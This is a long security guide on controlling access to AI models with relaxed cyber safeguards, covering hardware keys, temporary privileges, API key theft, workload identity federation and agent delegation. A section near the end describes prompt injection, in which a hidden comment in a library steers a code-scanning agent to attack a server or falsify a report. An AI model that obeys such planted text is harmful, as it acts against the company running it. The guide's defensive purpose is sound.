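An attacker can avoid a passkey if the account still accepts a weaker login method. He might use a fake page to tell the tester that her key isn't working and ask for a text-message code instead. OpenAI prevents this by disabling passwords and codes while Advanced Account Security is on. If a user turns the setting off, those methods all work again, although she may lose her Daybreak approval. A company has to remove weak methods from its own identity provider, including any that administrators kept for emergencies.

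Account recovery is a sign-in method too, and attackers may find it easier than the usual one. NIST recognises four kinds:

- a code that the user saves in advance
- a code sent to an address the user registered
- help from a contact the user chose earlier
- a repeat of identity proofing.

NIST requires a saved code to have at least 64 random bits and normally allows no more than 100 guesses. An attacker who used all 100 would have about a 1 in 180 quadrillion chance of guessing the code, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a six-digit code. The greater danger with a saved code is that someone finds it, for example in a photograph on the user's phone.

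Advanced Account Security lets users recover their accounts with saved single-use codes, which OpenAI calls recovery keys. After someone enters a valid code, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account. The delay is useful only if the real owner finds out in time. NIST requires a notification for every recovery. In its instructions, OpenAI describes email alerts for sign-ins but doesn't say whether starting a recovery also triggers one.

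The example company's weak point is more likely to be its help desk. An attacker could phone, claim to be a tester who has lost her key, and ask an administrator to register a new one. The company should make the tester collect the replacement in person, or have someone who knows her confirm the request by calling a number already on file.

A hardware key can't stop its owner from sharing or selling access, since he can mail the key to someone else and tell them the PIN. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that hardware keys make it harder and more expensive for criminals to resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells these keys, but its claim is plausible for stolen accounts because criminals can't copy the keys in bulk.

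### The cost of lockout

Stronger sign-in also locks out honest users. In an experiment Google ran alongside its 2019 study, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked for it. People can leave hardware keys at home too, and they may have fewer ways to get back in.

Lockouts are hardest on individuals. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password, add a new key or turn off Advanced Account Security for a locked-out user. A user who loses every sign-in method and all her recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Even with a recovery key, she has to wait the full 48 hours, which is a long time if she is responding to a break-in.

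Suppose a researcher has one physical key and a synced passkey, and somebody steals the physical key. She can still sign in with the passkey, and it makes sense to remove the stolen key from her account. But the account then has no qualifying key, so she can lose her Daybreak approval. To get it back, she would have to fix the setup, repeat identity verification and go through another review, with no guarantee of success. If she had registered a second physical key in advance, she could remove the stolen one and still have a qualifying key.

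A spare also makes lockout much less likely in the example company. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of going missing in a year, losses are independent and nobody replaces a lost key. If each of the 12 testers has one key, the chance that at least one tester gets locked out is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

With two keys each, a tester must lose both, so the chance falls to:

1 − (1 − 0.05²)^12 ≈ 3%

The real benefit is smaller if testers carry both keys in the same bag, since they will tend to lose both at once, and larger if the company replaces lost keys promptly.

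The company also has to cancel keys when people leave. NIST points out that there is no central list of cancelled passkeys for websites to check, because each site has its own public key. Single sign-on lets the company register testers' keys with its identity provider alone, so an administrator can remove a departing tester's keys in one place. The administrator must also end any sessions the tester still has open in the AI products, because removing a key doesn't necessarily sign the tester out.

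## Granting high privileges only for a limited time

If an administrator has standing privilege, someone who steals her session can change the company's settings while she is asleep. Just-in-time elevation gives her account higher permissions only during tasks for which she activates them. The example company can also use this method to withhold the testers' tier until someone approves a test, which it couldn't do with roles alone.

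### From request to expiry

Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Microsoft's identity service Entra, is a widely used system for this. Microsoft explains that a person can use an active role in PIM immediately, but must first activate a role she is only eligible for. Suppose the example company uses Entra, and one of its five administrators needs to change a setting.

1. Someone who manages roles has already made her eligible, either permanently or between two dates.
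2. She requests the role, says how long she needs it and gives a reason. The company sets the maximum, which can be anything from 1 to 24 hours. She can also limit the request to particular resources or choose a later start time.
3. She authenticates again, if the company requires it.
4. An approver accepts or refuses the request, if the company requires approval. If nobody answers within 24 hours, she has to submit a new one.
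5. PIM adds the role to her account within seconds.
6. When the time runs out, PIM removes the role, again within seconds. She can give it up early, but not in the first five minutes.
7. PIM records what happened in an audit history and notifies senior administrators.

A company can require multi-factor authentication when someone activates a role, but Microsoft warns that users may not see a prompt if they already authenticated that way earlier in the session. Someone who has stolen the session might then only need to type a reason. To prevent this, the company has to create a separate sign-in policy that requires authentication every time, and should make it accept only hardware keys. Even then, for 10 minutes after authenticating for one role, a user can activate others without another prompt.

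PIM can also require a support ticket number, but it doesn't check that the ticket exists. Once the administrator activates the role on a company laptop, she can use it on any other device where she signs in to the same account, unless a second policy prevents it.

Companies often set PIM up badly. *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), a series by the security-testing firm Compass Security, covers weak configurations the firm has seen in real assessments.

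### How much exposure it removes

One way to measure the benefit is to count account-hours, the hours in a week during which each account has its high permissions active. Five administrators with standing privilege expose 5 × 168 = 840 account-hours. If they make six activations a week between them, each lasting two hours, they expose 12, which is 1.4% as many. For n administrators, k activations a week and a window of w hours:

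remaining exposure = (k × w) / (168 × n)

| Activations a week | Window | Account-hours exposed | Share of 840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 hour | 6 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 2 hours | 12 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 10 hours | 60 | 7.1% |
| 6 | 24 hours | 144 | 17.1% |
| 25 | 10 hours | 250 | 29.8% |

The last row shows what happens if all five administrators activate their roles every morning out of habit.

The 1.4% figure is correct for a thief who gets into an administrator's account at a random moment and has to act at once. An attacker with malware on an administrator's laptop can wait until she activates her privileges. The five administrators each average 1.2 activations per week. If these happen at random times, the attacker has about a 70% chance (1 − e^(−1.2)) of seeing at least one within a week, and about a 91% chance within two weeks. Just-in-time elevation then delays him by a few days, which helps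 only if the company finds the malware in the meantime.

A thief might also request an activation himself. If the company requires neither fresh authentication nor approval, he can do this at any hour of the week, so the exposure is effectively still 840 hours. A company that sets only an expiry time is therefore protected mainly against accidents, such as an administrator changing the wrong setting while doing something else.

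Counting hours also doesn't measure what someone can do in that time. In two hours, an administrator could easily add an accomplice to the testers' group or create an API key, and that access would remain after the administrator's role expired. Somebody should check the changes made during each activation, especially any that gave access to another person or program.

### How long a window should last

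The time limit should be long enough for the task. If it is too short, people have to reactivate the role halfway through and will ask for a longer maximum or a standing privilege. The University of Connecticut lets staff activate roles for up to 10 hours at a time, according to its *Managing "Just in Time" Microsoft Admin Roles via Privileged Identity Management (PIM)*. That covers a full working day, but it also leaves the role active through lunch and for some time after most people have gone home.

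Changing one setting takes minutes, so the example company could give its administrators a maximum of two hours. Testers might need eight hours, because an attack on a test server can run all day. If four of the 12 testers work on approved tests in a given week and each activates the role for eight hours on five days, they expose 160 account-hours, compared with 2,016 if all 12 held the role permanently.

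### Who approves

With automatic approval, an eligible person gets the role as soon as she authenticates and gives a reason. This is fast and leaves a record, but nobody checks whether the reason is good. A human approver can refuse a request that makes no sense, such as one from an administrator who is on holiday.

PIM does not let people approve their own requests, and programs cannot approve any requests. Approvers don't need an administrative role, so the head of security could approve the administrators' requests without being able to change the settings herself, which preserves the separation of duties.

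"Two-person approval" can mean that one person makes a request and another approves it, or that two people besides the requester must approve it. PIM supports only the first. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers, but says that the first to respond decides the request and that PIM doesn't support multi-step approval. The additional approver covers for a colleague who is away.

The two arrangements have opposite strengths. Suppose each of two approvers answers within an hour 80% of the time and would approve 10% of malicious requests.

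| Rule | Chance of a complete answer within an hour | Chance of approving a malicious request |
|---|---|---|
| Either may decide | 96% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |

The 1% figure holds only if the approvers make their mistakes independently. In practice, the second may assume that the first has already checked. When either approver can grant a request alone, an attacker who knows the company can raise the chance of approval above 10% by sending the request when the more careless one is on duty.

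A company that uses PIM can still have one person make a tester eligible for the dates of a particular test and another person approve each activation. At the University of Connecticut, staff who can activate the owner role for a group then manage who is eligible in it, so eligibility decisions don't have to go through the central administrators.

Anyone who can change the rules can avoid these safeguards. Privileged Role Administrators can turn off the approval requirement. Microsoft also points out that Security Administrators can change or remove the sign-in policy that makes people authenticate again. Giving that role to all 40 members of the example company's security team, as its name might suggest, would let any of them weaken the protection around the administrators. Changes to these settings should also require activation and approval.

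### Emergencies

Requiring approval can leave administrators without access in an emergency, for example if a break-in begins at night, when the approvers are asleep and no administrator has an active role. PIM can even lock a company out completely. According to Microsoft, this happens if all the senior administrators are only eligible for their roles, activation requires approval, and nobody has named any approvers. PIM would then normally send requests to senior administrators with active roles, but in this case none exist.

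Microsoft tells companies to name approvers and to set up emergency access accounts, which have standing privilege and do not depend on anyone's approval. The example company might keep two, each with its own hardware key in a sealed envelope in a different safe. Any sign-in to either account should set off an alarm to several people, and the company should test both accounts regularly to make sure the keys still work.

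Two emergency accounts with standing privilege add 336 account-hours of exposure a week, which raises the total from 12 to 348, or 41% of the original 840. This somewhat overstates their risk, because nobody reads email or browses the web with an emergency account, and a thief would have to steal a physical key. But these accounts still make up most of the remaining exposure. If staff start using one for routine work because it is quicker, the whole system loses most of its benefit.

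Testers need a different arrangement. During a break-in, the company could let them activate their role without prior approval. It would notify the head of security immediately and have her review each use the next day. She could cancel an activation that looked wrong, although by then the tester might already have used it.

### Fatigue among approvers

If all 12 testers activate their role once every working day, approvers get 60 requests a week, or about 3,000 a year. Perhaps one request in 10,000 is malicious, so an approver who handled all of them would see a malicious one about every three years. The rest would be honest requests from colleagues waiting to start work, and most people would soon approve requests without reading them.

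The company can reduce the number of decisions by approving each test once instead of approving access every day. When a client or a system's owner authorises a two-week test by four testers, one person checks the authorisation and makes those four eligible for the role until the test ends. They can then activate the role each morning with a hardware key and no further approval. This replaces 40 decisions with one that deserves some attention. The administrators make only about six requests a week, so a human can reasonably check each one.

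Extensions need the same care. PIM lets users request more time when their eligibility is about to expire, and Microsoft says administrators can wait for these requests to arrive. If an administrator approves every request, the end date no longer limits access. Requiring a new authorisation from the system's owner would be safer.

An auditor can measure whether approvers are paying attention by arranging a few requests with cancelled ticket numbers and counting how many they approve. Refusal rates are less informative, because a rate of zero could mean that approvers are careless or that every request was genuine.

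### How long the Daybreak switch stays on

OpenAI's switch for relaxed safeguards resembles just-in-time elevation but omits most of its steps. An owner first allows certain people or projects to use Daybreak, which is similar to making them eligible for elevation. An approved user then turns on the switch herself. OpenAI does not describe requiring her to enter a reason, authenticate again or get a second person's approval.

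Its duration depends on how she uses the model.

| Route | How the user turns on relaxed safeguards | How long they stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex app | A switch in the model picker | OpenAI describes it as applying to a request, but gives no expiry time |
| Codex command line | The command `/daybreak` | Unclear |
| Codex command line, unattended | The option `-c daybreak=true` | One run |
| Responses API | A setting in the request | One request |

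In the command-line tool, the setting may last beyond one session, because OpenAI advises users who can't find a model to start a new session after enabling Daybreak. Users can probably also leave it on deliberately, since OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that lasting changes usually go in the configuration file, while the `-c` option changes a setting for a single run. Even the per-request setting becomes permanent in practice once a programmer writes it into a script that runs every night.

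OpenAI's instructions also conflict for people who sign in to Codex with an API key. The onboarding guide describes no separate switch for them, but the troubleshooting guide describes one in newer versions of the app. The example company should test each version it has installed by sending the same harmless request for an exploit with the switch on and off. If a version has no switch, relaxed safeguards may depend only on the project's settings.

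The switch is still useful. Ordinary safeguards don't obstruct much of a tester's daily work, so she can often leave it off. During that time, the model is more likely to refuse a software agent that misreads her instructions or follows hidden ones from a web page. Like the setting in API requests, the switch doesn't stop a dishonest tester or a thief using her session. OpenAI doesn't appear to rely on time limits here. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, it lists its access controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations.

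A company can add the missing steps itself. PIM can make group membership temporary, and ChatGPT Enterprise can take groups from a company's identity provider. If Daybreak Red is on only for the testers' group, a tester would activate her membership, wait for the update to reach ChatGPT, and then turn on the switch. OpenAI tells administrators to allow about 10 minutes for changes to workspace access. When her membership expires, she would lose the tier after a similar wait, even if she left the switch on.

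The same approach could limit some administrators. In Claude Enterprise, a custom role can include an Owner's powers, so the company could assign that role to a group with temporary membership. API projects are harder to limit this way, because anyone with the project's key has access. An API organisation owner would have to turn Daybreak on for the project before a test and off afterwards, and the company should include turning it off in the test plan so that somebody is responsible for it.

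### The developer's own staff

The controls on customers depend on settings that some of the developer's employees can change. An engineer with enough access could turn off the filters for every customer or approve an organisation that had failed its checks. Another might be able to copy the model's weights.

Just-in-time elevation works well for changes to deployment settings because they are usually planned in advance, and a colleague can review the exact change as well as the request for access. The developer can reverse a bad change that gets past review, but can't take back answers the model has already given.

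Time limits do much less to protect a model's weights. Someone could copy 2 terabytes of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes, well within a two-hour window, and the developer could not get them back. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days. For weights, it therefore matters more to require a second person's approval for access, limit the speed of outgoing traffic and keep people away from the raw files altogether.

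In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that permissions for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them, but did not say how long they lasted. It also said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party. When Anthropic activated its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it said it required two-party authorization for access to weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

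Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* instead refers to security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defines five levels by the kind of attacker a developer could withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing how many people can reach them. Time limits alone don't reduce that number. If a hundred engineers can each activate access for two hours, a spy has a hundred people to recruit, even if the total hours of exposure are small. The example company took advice on least privilege from RAND's shorter guide, which gives only general principles and sets neither time limits nor a two-person rule.

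Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. For risk treatment, which includes protecting the weights and safeguarding against misuse, the median was 21%.

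Stelling and colleagues assessed whether each company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies actually do. The scores therefore don't measure security. A developer could have excellent controls on its staff and leave them out of its framework, or could promise a two-person rule and let engineers bypass it. Internal auditors would be well placed to notice gaps between a company's documents and its practice, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving them.

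The frameworks' wording makes them hard to check, even for someone with access to the records. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and often promised to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. A promise that two named groups must both approve every copy of the weights would be much easier to test, because a log entry with only one approval would show a breach.

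Companies may have a legal reason to avoid such promises, since a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Developers could also reasonably object that detailed descriptions of their controls would help attackers, but a thief would gain little from knowing how many people have standing access to the weights or how often staff used an emergency account last year. An outside auditor could check both numbers against the logs.

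## Authenticating software and agents that call the model

The example company's code scanner runs at night, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key or type its PIN. An engineer could leave a key plugged into the server and build a device to press it, but the touch would no longer show that a person was present. Programs need credentials that work unattended, usually API keys.

An API key can undo the protection that a hardware key gives a person's account. Suppose a tester signs in with her hardware key, creates an API key for the testers' project and pastes it into a script. Anyone who copies the script can call the model without her hardware key or PIN. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that API keys don't prove identity and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

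### How criminals steal and sell access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a scheme to abuse AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts. Members then altered what the services would do and resold access to them, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

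Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports cases of stolen AI access investigated by Google and its security firm Mandiant. One thief, who supplied keys to a resale service called Jet Night, made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers infer from the price that the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

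Other criminals use the keys for attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, set a spending limit and supply a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security firm Bitsight could not verify. A key stolen from the testers' project at the example company would be especially useful to these buyers because the model would refuse fewer of their requests.

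A thief may still have access after the company deletes a stolen key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one group tried to use stolen keys to create more, and that another intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to avoid usage limits. After a theft, the company should therefore look for keys and service accounts created while the thief had access. It should also set an alert for AI services it doesn't use, since intruders in several of Mandiant's cases switched on services that had been off.

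Attackers don't need to steal a key if a model requires no authentication. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers. Its suppliers looked for exposed systems, including self-hosted models that required no authentication, and began attacking within hours of a system appearing in public scan results. The example company's self-hosted model therefore needs authentication even if the company has never shared the model's address.

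### What an expiry date can do

Someone creating an API key in Claude Console can choose to have it expire after 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or a custom period, or not at all. Nobody can change this setting later, and an organisation can set a maximum lifetime for all its keys.

The Jet Night theft shows how short a credential's lifetime has to be to make much difference. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has a 95% chance (160/168) of lasting at least eight more hours, so a weekly expiry would probably not have interrupted the thief, who cost the victim roughly $2,000 a minute. A one-hour access token would have 30 minutes left on average, enough to run up about $62,000 at that rate. A ten-minute token would have five minutes left, enough for about $10,000. For a restricted model, the bill is a poor measure of the damage, because one working exploit may cost very little to generate.

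Weekly expiry is more useful against forgotten keys, such as one in an old script that somebody publishes a year later. Tying a key to an identity also helps. Anthropic's personal keys stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, and service account keys stop when an administrator archives the account. An older workspace key can keep working after the tester who created it has left.

### Workload identity federation, step by step

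With workload identity federation, a program uses a signed identity from the platform it runs on to get a short-lived access token, so there is no API key to steal. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), the feature became generally available in June.

In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator first sets up a service account, an issuer and a rule. The issuer is an identity provider whose signatures Anthropic should accept, such as Google Cloud, Microsoft Entra or GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on code stored in GitHub. The rule specifies which identities from that issuer may use the service account.

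If the example company's scanner runs on GitHub Actions, its rule could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Value for the scanner | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub Actions | Use of identities signed by another provider |
| Audience | A name the company chooses for this purpose | Use of an identity token meant for another service |
| Repository | `firm/code-scanner` | Access by the company's other code, or by strangers' code |
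| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | Access by a version of the scanner that nobody has approved |
| Workspace | The scanner's own | Access to the testers' workspace |
| Scope | `workspace:inference` | Managing stored files and other resources |
| Token lifetime | 600 seconds | Long use of a stolen access token |

When the scanner starts work:

1. GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed statement of the repository, branch and expiry time.
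2. Anthropic's client software in the scanner sends the token to Anthropic, along with the IDs of the rule and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against GitHub's public keys. It also checks that the token is current, that nobody has exchanged it before and that it meets every condition in the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account. Its permissions are those that both the rule's scope and the service account's role allow.
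5. The client software sends the access token with each request to the model.
6. The software tries to get a new access token 120 seconds before the old one expires. If it can't reach Anthropic, it carries on with the old token, but a failure in the last 30 seconds produces an error.

Each exchange normally needs a new identity token. A thief who copies the scanner's token after the scanner has exchanged it cannot exchange it again. If the thief exchanges it first, the scanner's attempt fails and the Console records the reuse. The usual cause of such a record is faulty retry code, but the company should still investigate it. This reuse check works only if the token carries a unique ID, and an administrator who switches it off for an issuer disables it for all of that issuer's rules.

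Anthropic gives the same reply, "Authentication failed", whenever it rejects an identity token, so that an attacker can't work out the rule by trial and error. Administrators can find the reason in the Console's authentication history, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*.

### How long the access token lasts

The lifetime depends on the rule's limit, L, and the remaining life of the identity token, r, both in seconds:

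access token lifetime = max(60, min(L, 2r))

This is the lesser of the rule's limit and twice the identity token's remaining life, but never less than 60 seconds.

| Rule's limit (L) | Identity token has left (r) | Twice that (2r) | Access token lasts | Time it outlives the identity token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 3,600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |
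| 3,600 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 86,400 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 3,600 |

If the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. If the identity token has 20 seconds left, the access token lasts a minute, so the client software should start trying to replace it immediately. The last row uses the maximum limit for a rule, 24 hours, but by default Anthropic only accepts identity tokens with a total lifetime of an hour or less, so the access token can't last more than about two hours.

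The formula also gives the longest time a thief could keep access after the company cuts off the scanner at its identity provider. Suppose he copied an unused one-hour identity token just before the cut-off. With a 3,600-second rule, he gets the most time by waiting 30 minutes and then exchanging it for a one-hour access token, which gives him 90 minutes in total. Lowering the rule's limit to 600 seconds reduces this only to 65 minutes, because he can wait 55 minutes and still get a 10-minute access token. The company should therefore shorten the identity tokens too, and archive the rule in Claude Console to prevent any new exchange.

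### Where federation can fail

GitHub signs identity tokens for all its customers, so a rule that is too broad could admit other customers' programs. Anthropic rejects rules that set no condition on the program's identity, but it can't tell whether a condition is too broad. For example, a rule that accepted every identity starting with `repo:firm` would also admit a GitHub account called `firm-tools`, which an attacker could register. Adding a slash, as in `repo:firm/`, limits the rule to the company's own account.

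An attacker who gets into the build system can request identity tokens just as the scanner does. Techzine reports that malware called DUSTMAKER steals such tokens from GitHub Actions and uses them to publish software packages with valid proof of origin. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach in which attackers moved from a build system into a company's cloud by abusing OpenID Connect, the protocol behind these tokens. A permanent cloud password that can generate identity tokens is as dangerous as the API key it replaced.

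The most valuable target is the private key with which the identity provider signs its tokens, because a thief could use it to forge an identity for any program. Short token lifetimes wouldn't help, since the thief could keep making new tokens. In September NIST (2026) finalised IR 8587, a set of guidelines on protecting tokens. They cite an attack of this kind, in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to break into government email accounts and take more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The guidelines cover how to protect signing keys, limit what each key can sign and verify tokens before granting access.

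A company can also set up federation correctly but keep authenticating with an old API key. If the key remains in the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, the client software uses it and ignores the federation settings. The requests still succeed, so nothing appears wrong. The company should remove the variable everywhere, run `ant auth status` to check which credential the program is using, and then delete the key.

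### Anthropic's rules for approved organisations

Anthropic's rules on API keys for its cyber tiers appear in the list of controls that an organisation says in its application that it has, and in the conditions that Claude Console checks before activating a workspace.

| Tier | What the organisation declares | What the Console requires |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, before 15 December 2026 | It replaces API keys at least every seven days | Any API keys expire within seven days |
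| Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | It uses no static or long-lived API keys | No API keys |
| Red Team Access and Specialized Access | It replaces API keys at least every seven days | No API keys |

The two sets of rules differ most in the bottom row. A testing firm that changes its keys every week could truthfully make the declaration, be approved and then find that its workspace won't activate. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The declaration may be meant to cover keys elsewhere in the organisation, whereas the Console's rule applies only to workspaces with cyber access. Either way, a firm needs to follow the Console's rule to activate its workspace.

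Replacing a key doesn't make the old one expire. An administrator can create a new key every Monday and forget to delete the old ones, which all keep working. The Console's rule prevents this by requiring an expiry date on each key.

It is less clear whether the December rule bans every kind of key on other platforms. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic publishes software that generates API keys lasting 12 hours by default. These are neither static nor long-lived, but they are still API keys. A customer can avoid the question by using the platform's main method, in which the program signs each request with its Amazon credentials.

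In the example company, the scanner could use a seven-day key until 14 December, but moving it to federation now would make sense. The testers already can't use API keys with Red Team Access. A tester working at her desk can run `ant auth login` and sign in interactively with her hardware key. The software may store a refresh token on her laptop to renew her access, and malware could still steal that token and use it.

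### Tokens that work only with a private key

The access tokens from Anthropic's federation are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. Two internet standards reduce this risk by tying a token to a private key that the program holds.

With mutual TLS, the program and the server each prove their identity with a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a fingerprint of the program's certificate, and the server accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the certificate's private key.

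Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) does something similar within each request:

1. The program creates a key pair and signs its request for a token.
2. The server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the program's public key.
3. For each later request, the program signs a short proof that includes the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a fingerprint of the token.
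4. The server verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

DPoP is often easier to add to a large service. Many services end the encrypted connection at an outer server, so the program that handles the request doesn't receive the caller's certificate, but it does receive the DPoP proof, which is sent with the request.

NIST says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft for both people and programs. Anthropic's federation doesn't support either standard for its access tokens, which are always bearer tokens. Signed requests on Amazon's cloud give some of the same protection, because the program signs the request with its secret instead of sending the secret. For its self-hosted model, the example company controls both the scanner and the gateway, so it could require mutual TLS between them.

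None of these methods helps if the thief takes both the token and the private key, which is easy when they are in files on the same server. The company should store the private key in a security chip where it can. Malware on the server could still use the chip to sign requests, just as malware on a laptop can use a session after the tester signs in.

### Agents that act for a person

The scanner does the same job for the whole company. Other agents, such as a coding agent that a tester asks to reproduce a flaw, take instructions from one person. The company has to decide whether such an agent gets the tester's permissions, its own, or a combination of the two.

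| Arrangement | Permissions that apply | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the person's account | All of the person's | The person |
| The agent uses only its own account | All of the agent's | The agent |
| The agent uses a delegated token | Those that both have and the task needs | Both |

The first arrangement is the easiest, and NIST says it has become common. It gives the agent access to everything the tester can reach, including systems that have nothing to do with the flaw. If the agent deletes a database, the log records the deletion as hers, and she can't prove otherwise. A personal API key has the same effect, because every request made with it counts as hers.

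Using only the agent's own account has the same flaw as the internal chat page that forwarded everyone's questions with one key. A developer cleared only for ordinary use could ask the scanner to write an exploit and get help that the model would refuse if he asked it directly. Security specialists call a program like this scanner a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

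Delegation avoids both problems by limiting the agent to an overlap:

available permissions = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

The developer then gets only ordinary use of the model through the scanner, and the tester's agent can reach only the systems she needs to study the flaw.

OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, can record delegation. A program can exchange the tester's token for one that names her as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent as the current actor and keep the first in the record. NIST mentions a newer proposal, Transaction Tokens, which would carry this information along a chain of people and agents and reduce the permissions at each step.

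Anthropic's federation logs each exchange and request under the service account and doesn't record delegation in this way, so the example company would have to record separately which employee gave the scanner each job. The company would also have to compare that employee's permissions with the scanner's before the job starts, because Anthropic's check covers only the scanner.

### Text that steers an agent

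Suppose the scanner reads a free software library, and an attacker has hidden a comment in it telling AI tools to confirm a flaw by attacking a particular server. This is called prompt injection. Authentication can't stop it, because the request comes from the real scanner with a valid access token.

AWS recommends enforcing limits with fixed controls outside the model's reasoning rather than with instructions to the model. The company could give the scanner read-only access to the company's code and block all the scanner's outgoing connections except those to the model and its report storage. The hidden comment might still cause the model to try to attack the server, but the connection would fail.

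The company should also keep credentials where the agent can't read them, so that no text can trick it into revealing them. Anthropic's *Token reference* describes a system in which a separate proxy holds the credentials that Claude's agents use with cloud services, and the environment where Claude runs code never receives them. The tokens that Claude presents to a company's own gateway last ten minutes, and nobody can revoke them early. Claude reuses each token for several minutes, so a gateway that rejected repeated tokens, as Anthropic does in federation, would block legitimate requests.

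Outside controls can't prevent every kind of manipulation. A hidden comment might tell the scanner to report that a dangerous library is safe. The company allows the scanner to write reports, so no access rule would stop it from writing a false one. The company would need another check on the results, such as a second scan with a different tool.

Asking a person to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. NIST warns that agents' requests can cause approval fatigue too. It mentions one alternative, approved "flight plans", in which a person reviews what an agent intends to do before it starts. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions might ask for a password, so the company should tell staff never to give one to an agent.

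### Work on standards

NIST began a project on agent identity in February. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to link those actions to a person's approval. They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives programs cryptographic identities. The first phase covers agents that companies run themselves and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. Model developers face a harder problem because they receive requests from agents that their customers built.

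In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary access and a log that the agent can't alter. More than 600 responses to the February paper helped shape the principles. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every principle, and it plans a practical guide with working examples.

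Delegation is the least developed part. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that existing frameworks can handle simple agents but lists delegated authority among the open problems for more autonomous ones. The FIDO Alliance, which develops the standards behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity. These could let a person authorise an agent without handing over a password, but NIST describes the work as early-stage. Until such standards are ready, the example company can give each agent its own service account, restrict what that account can reach and record who requested each job.

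## Covering every route to the model and testing the controls

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only a small group of partners could use Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They reportedly reached it through a contractor, without passing Anthropic's checks on its partners. A company can have the same problem if it sets up roles, hardware keys and time limits on one route to a model but leaves another unprotected.

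### What is known about the Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the activity went further. Reuters (2026) attributed the other claims to Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had viewed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives more of that person's account.

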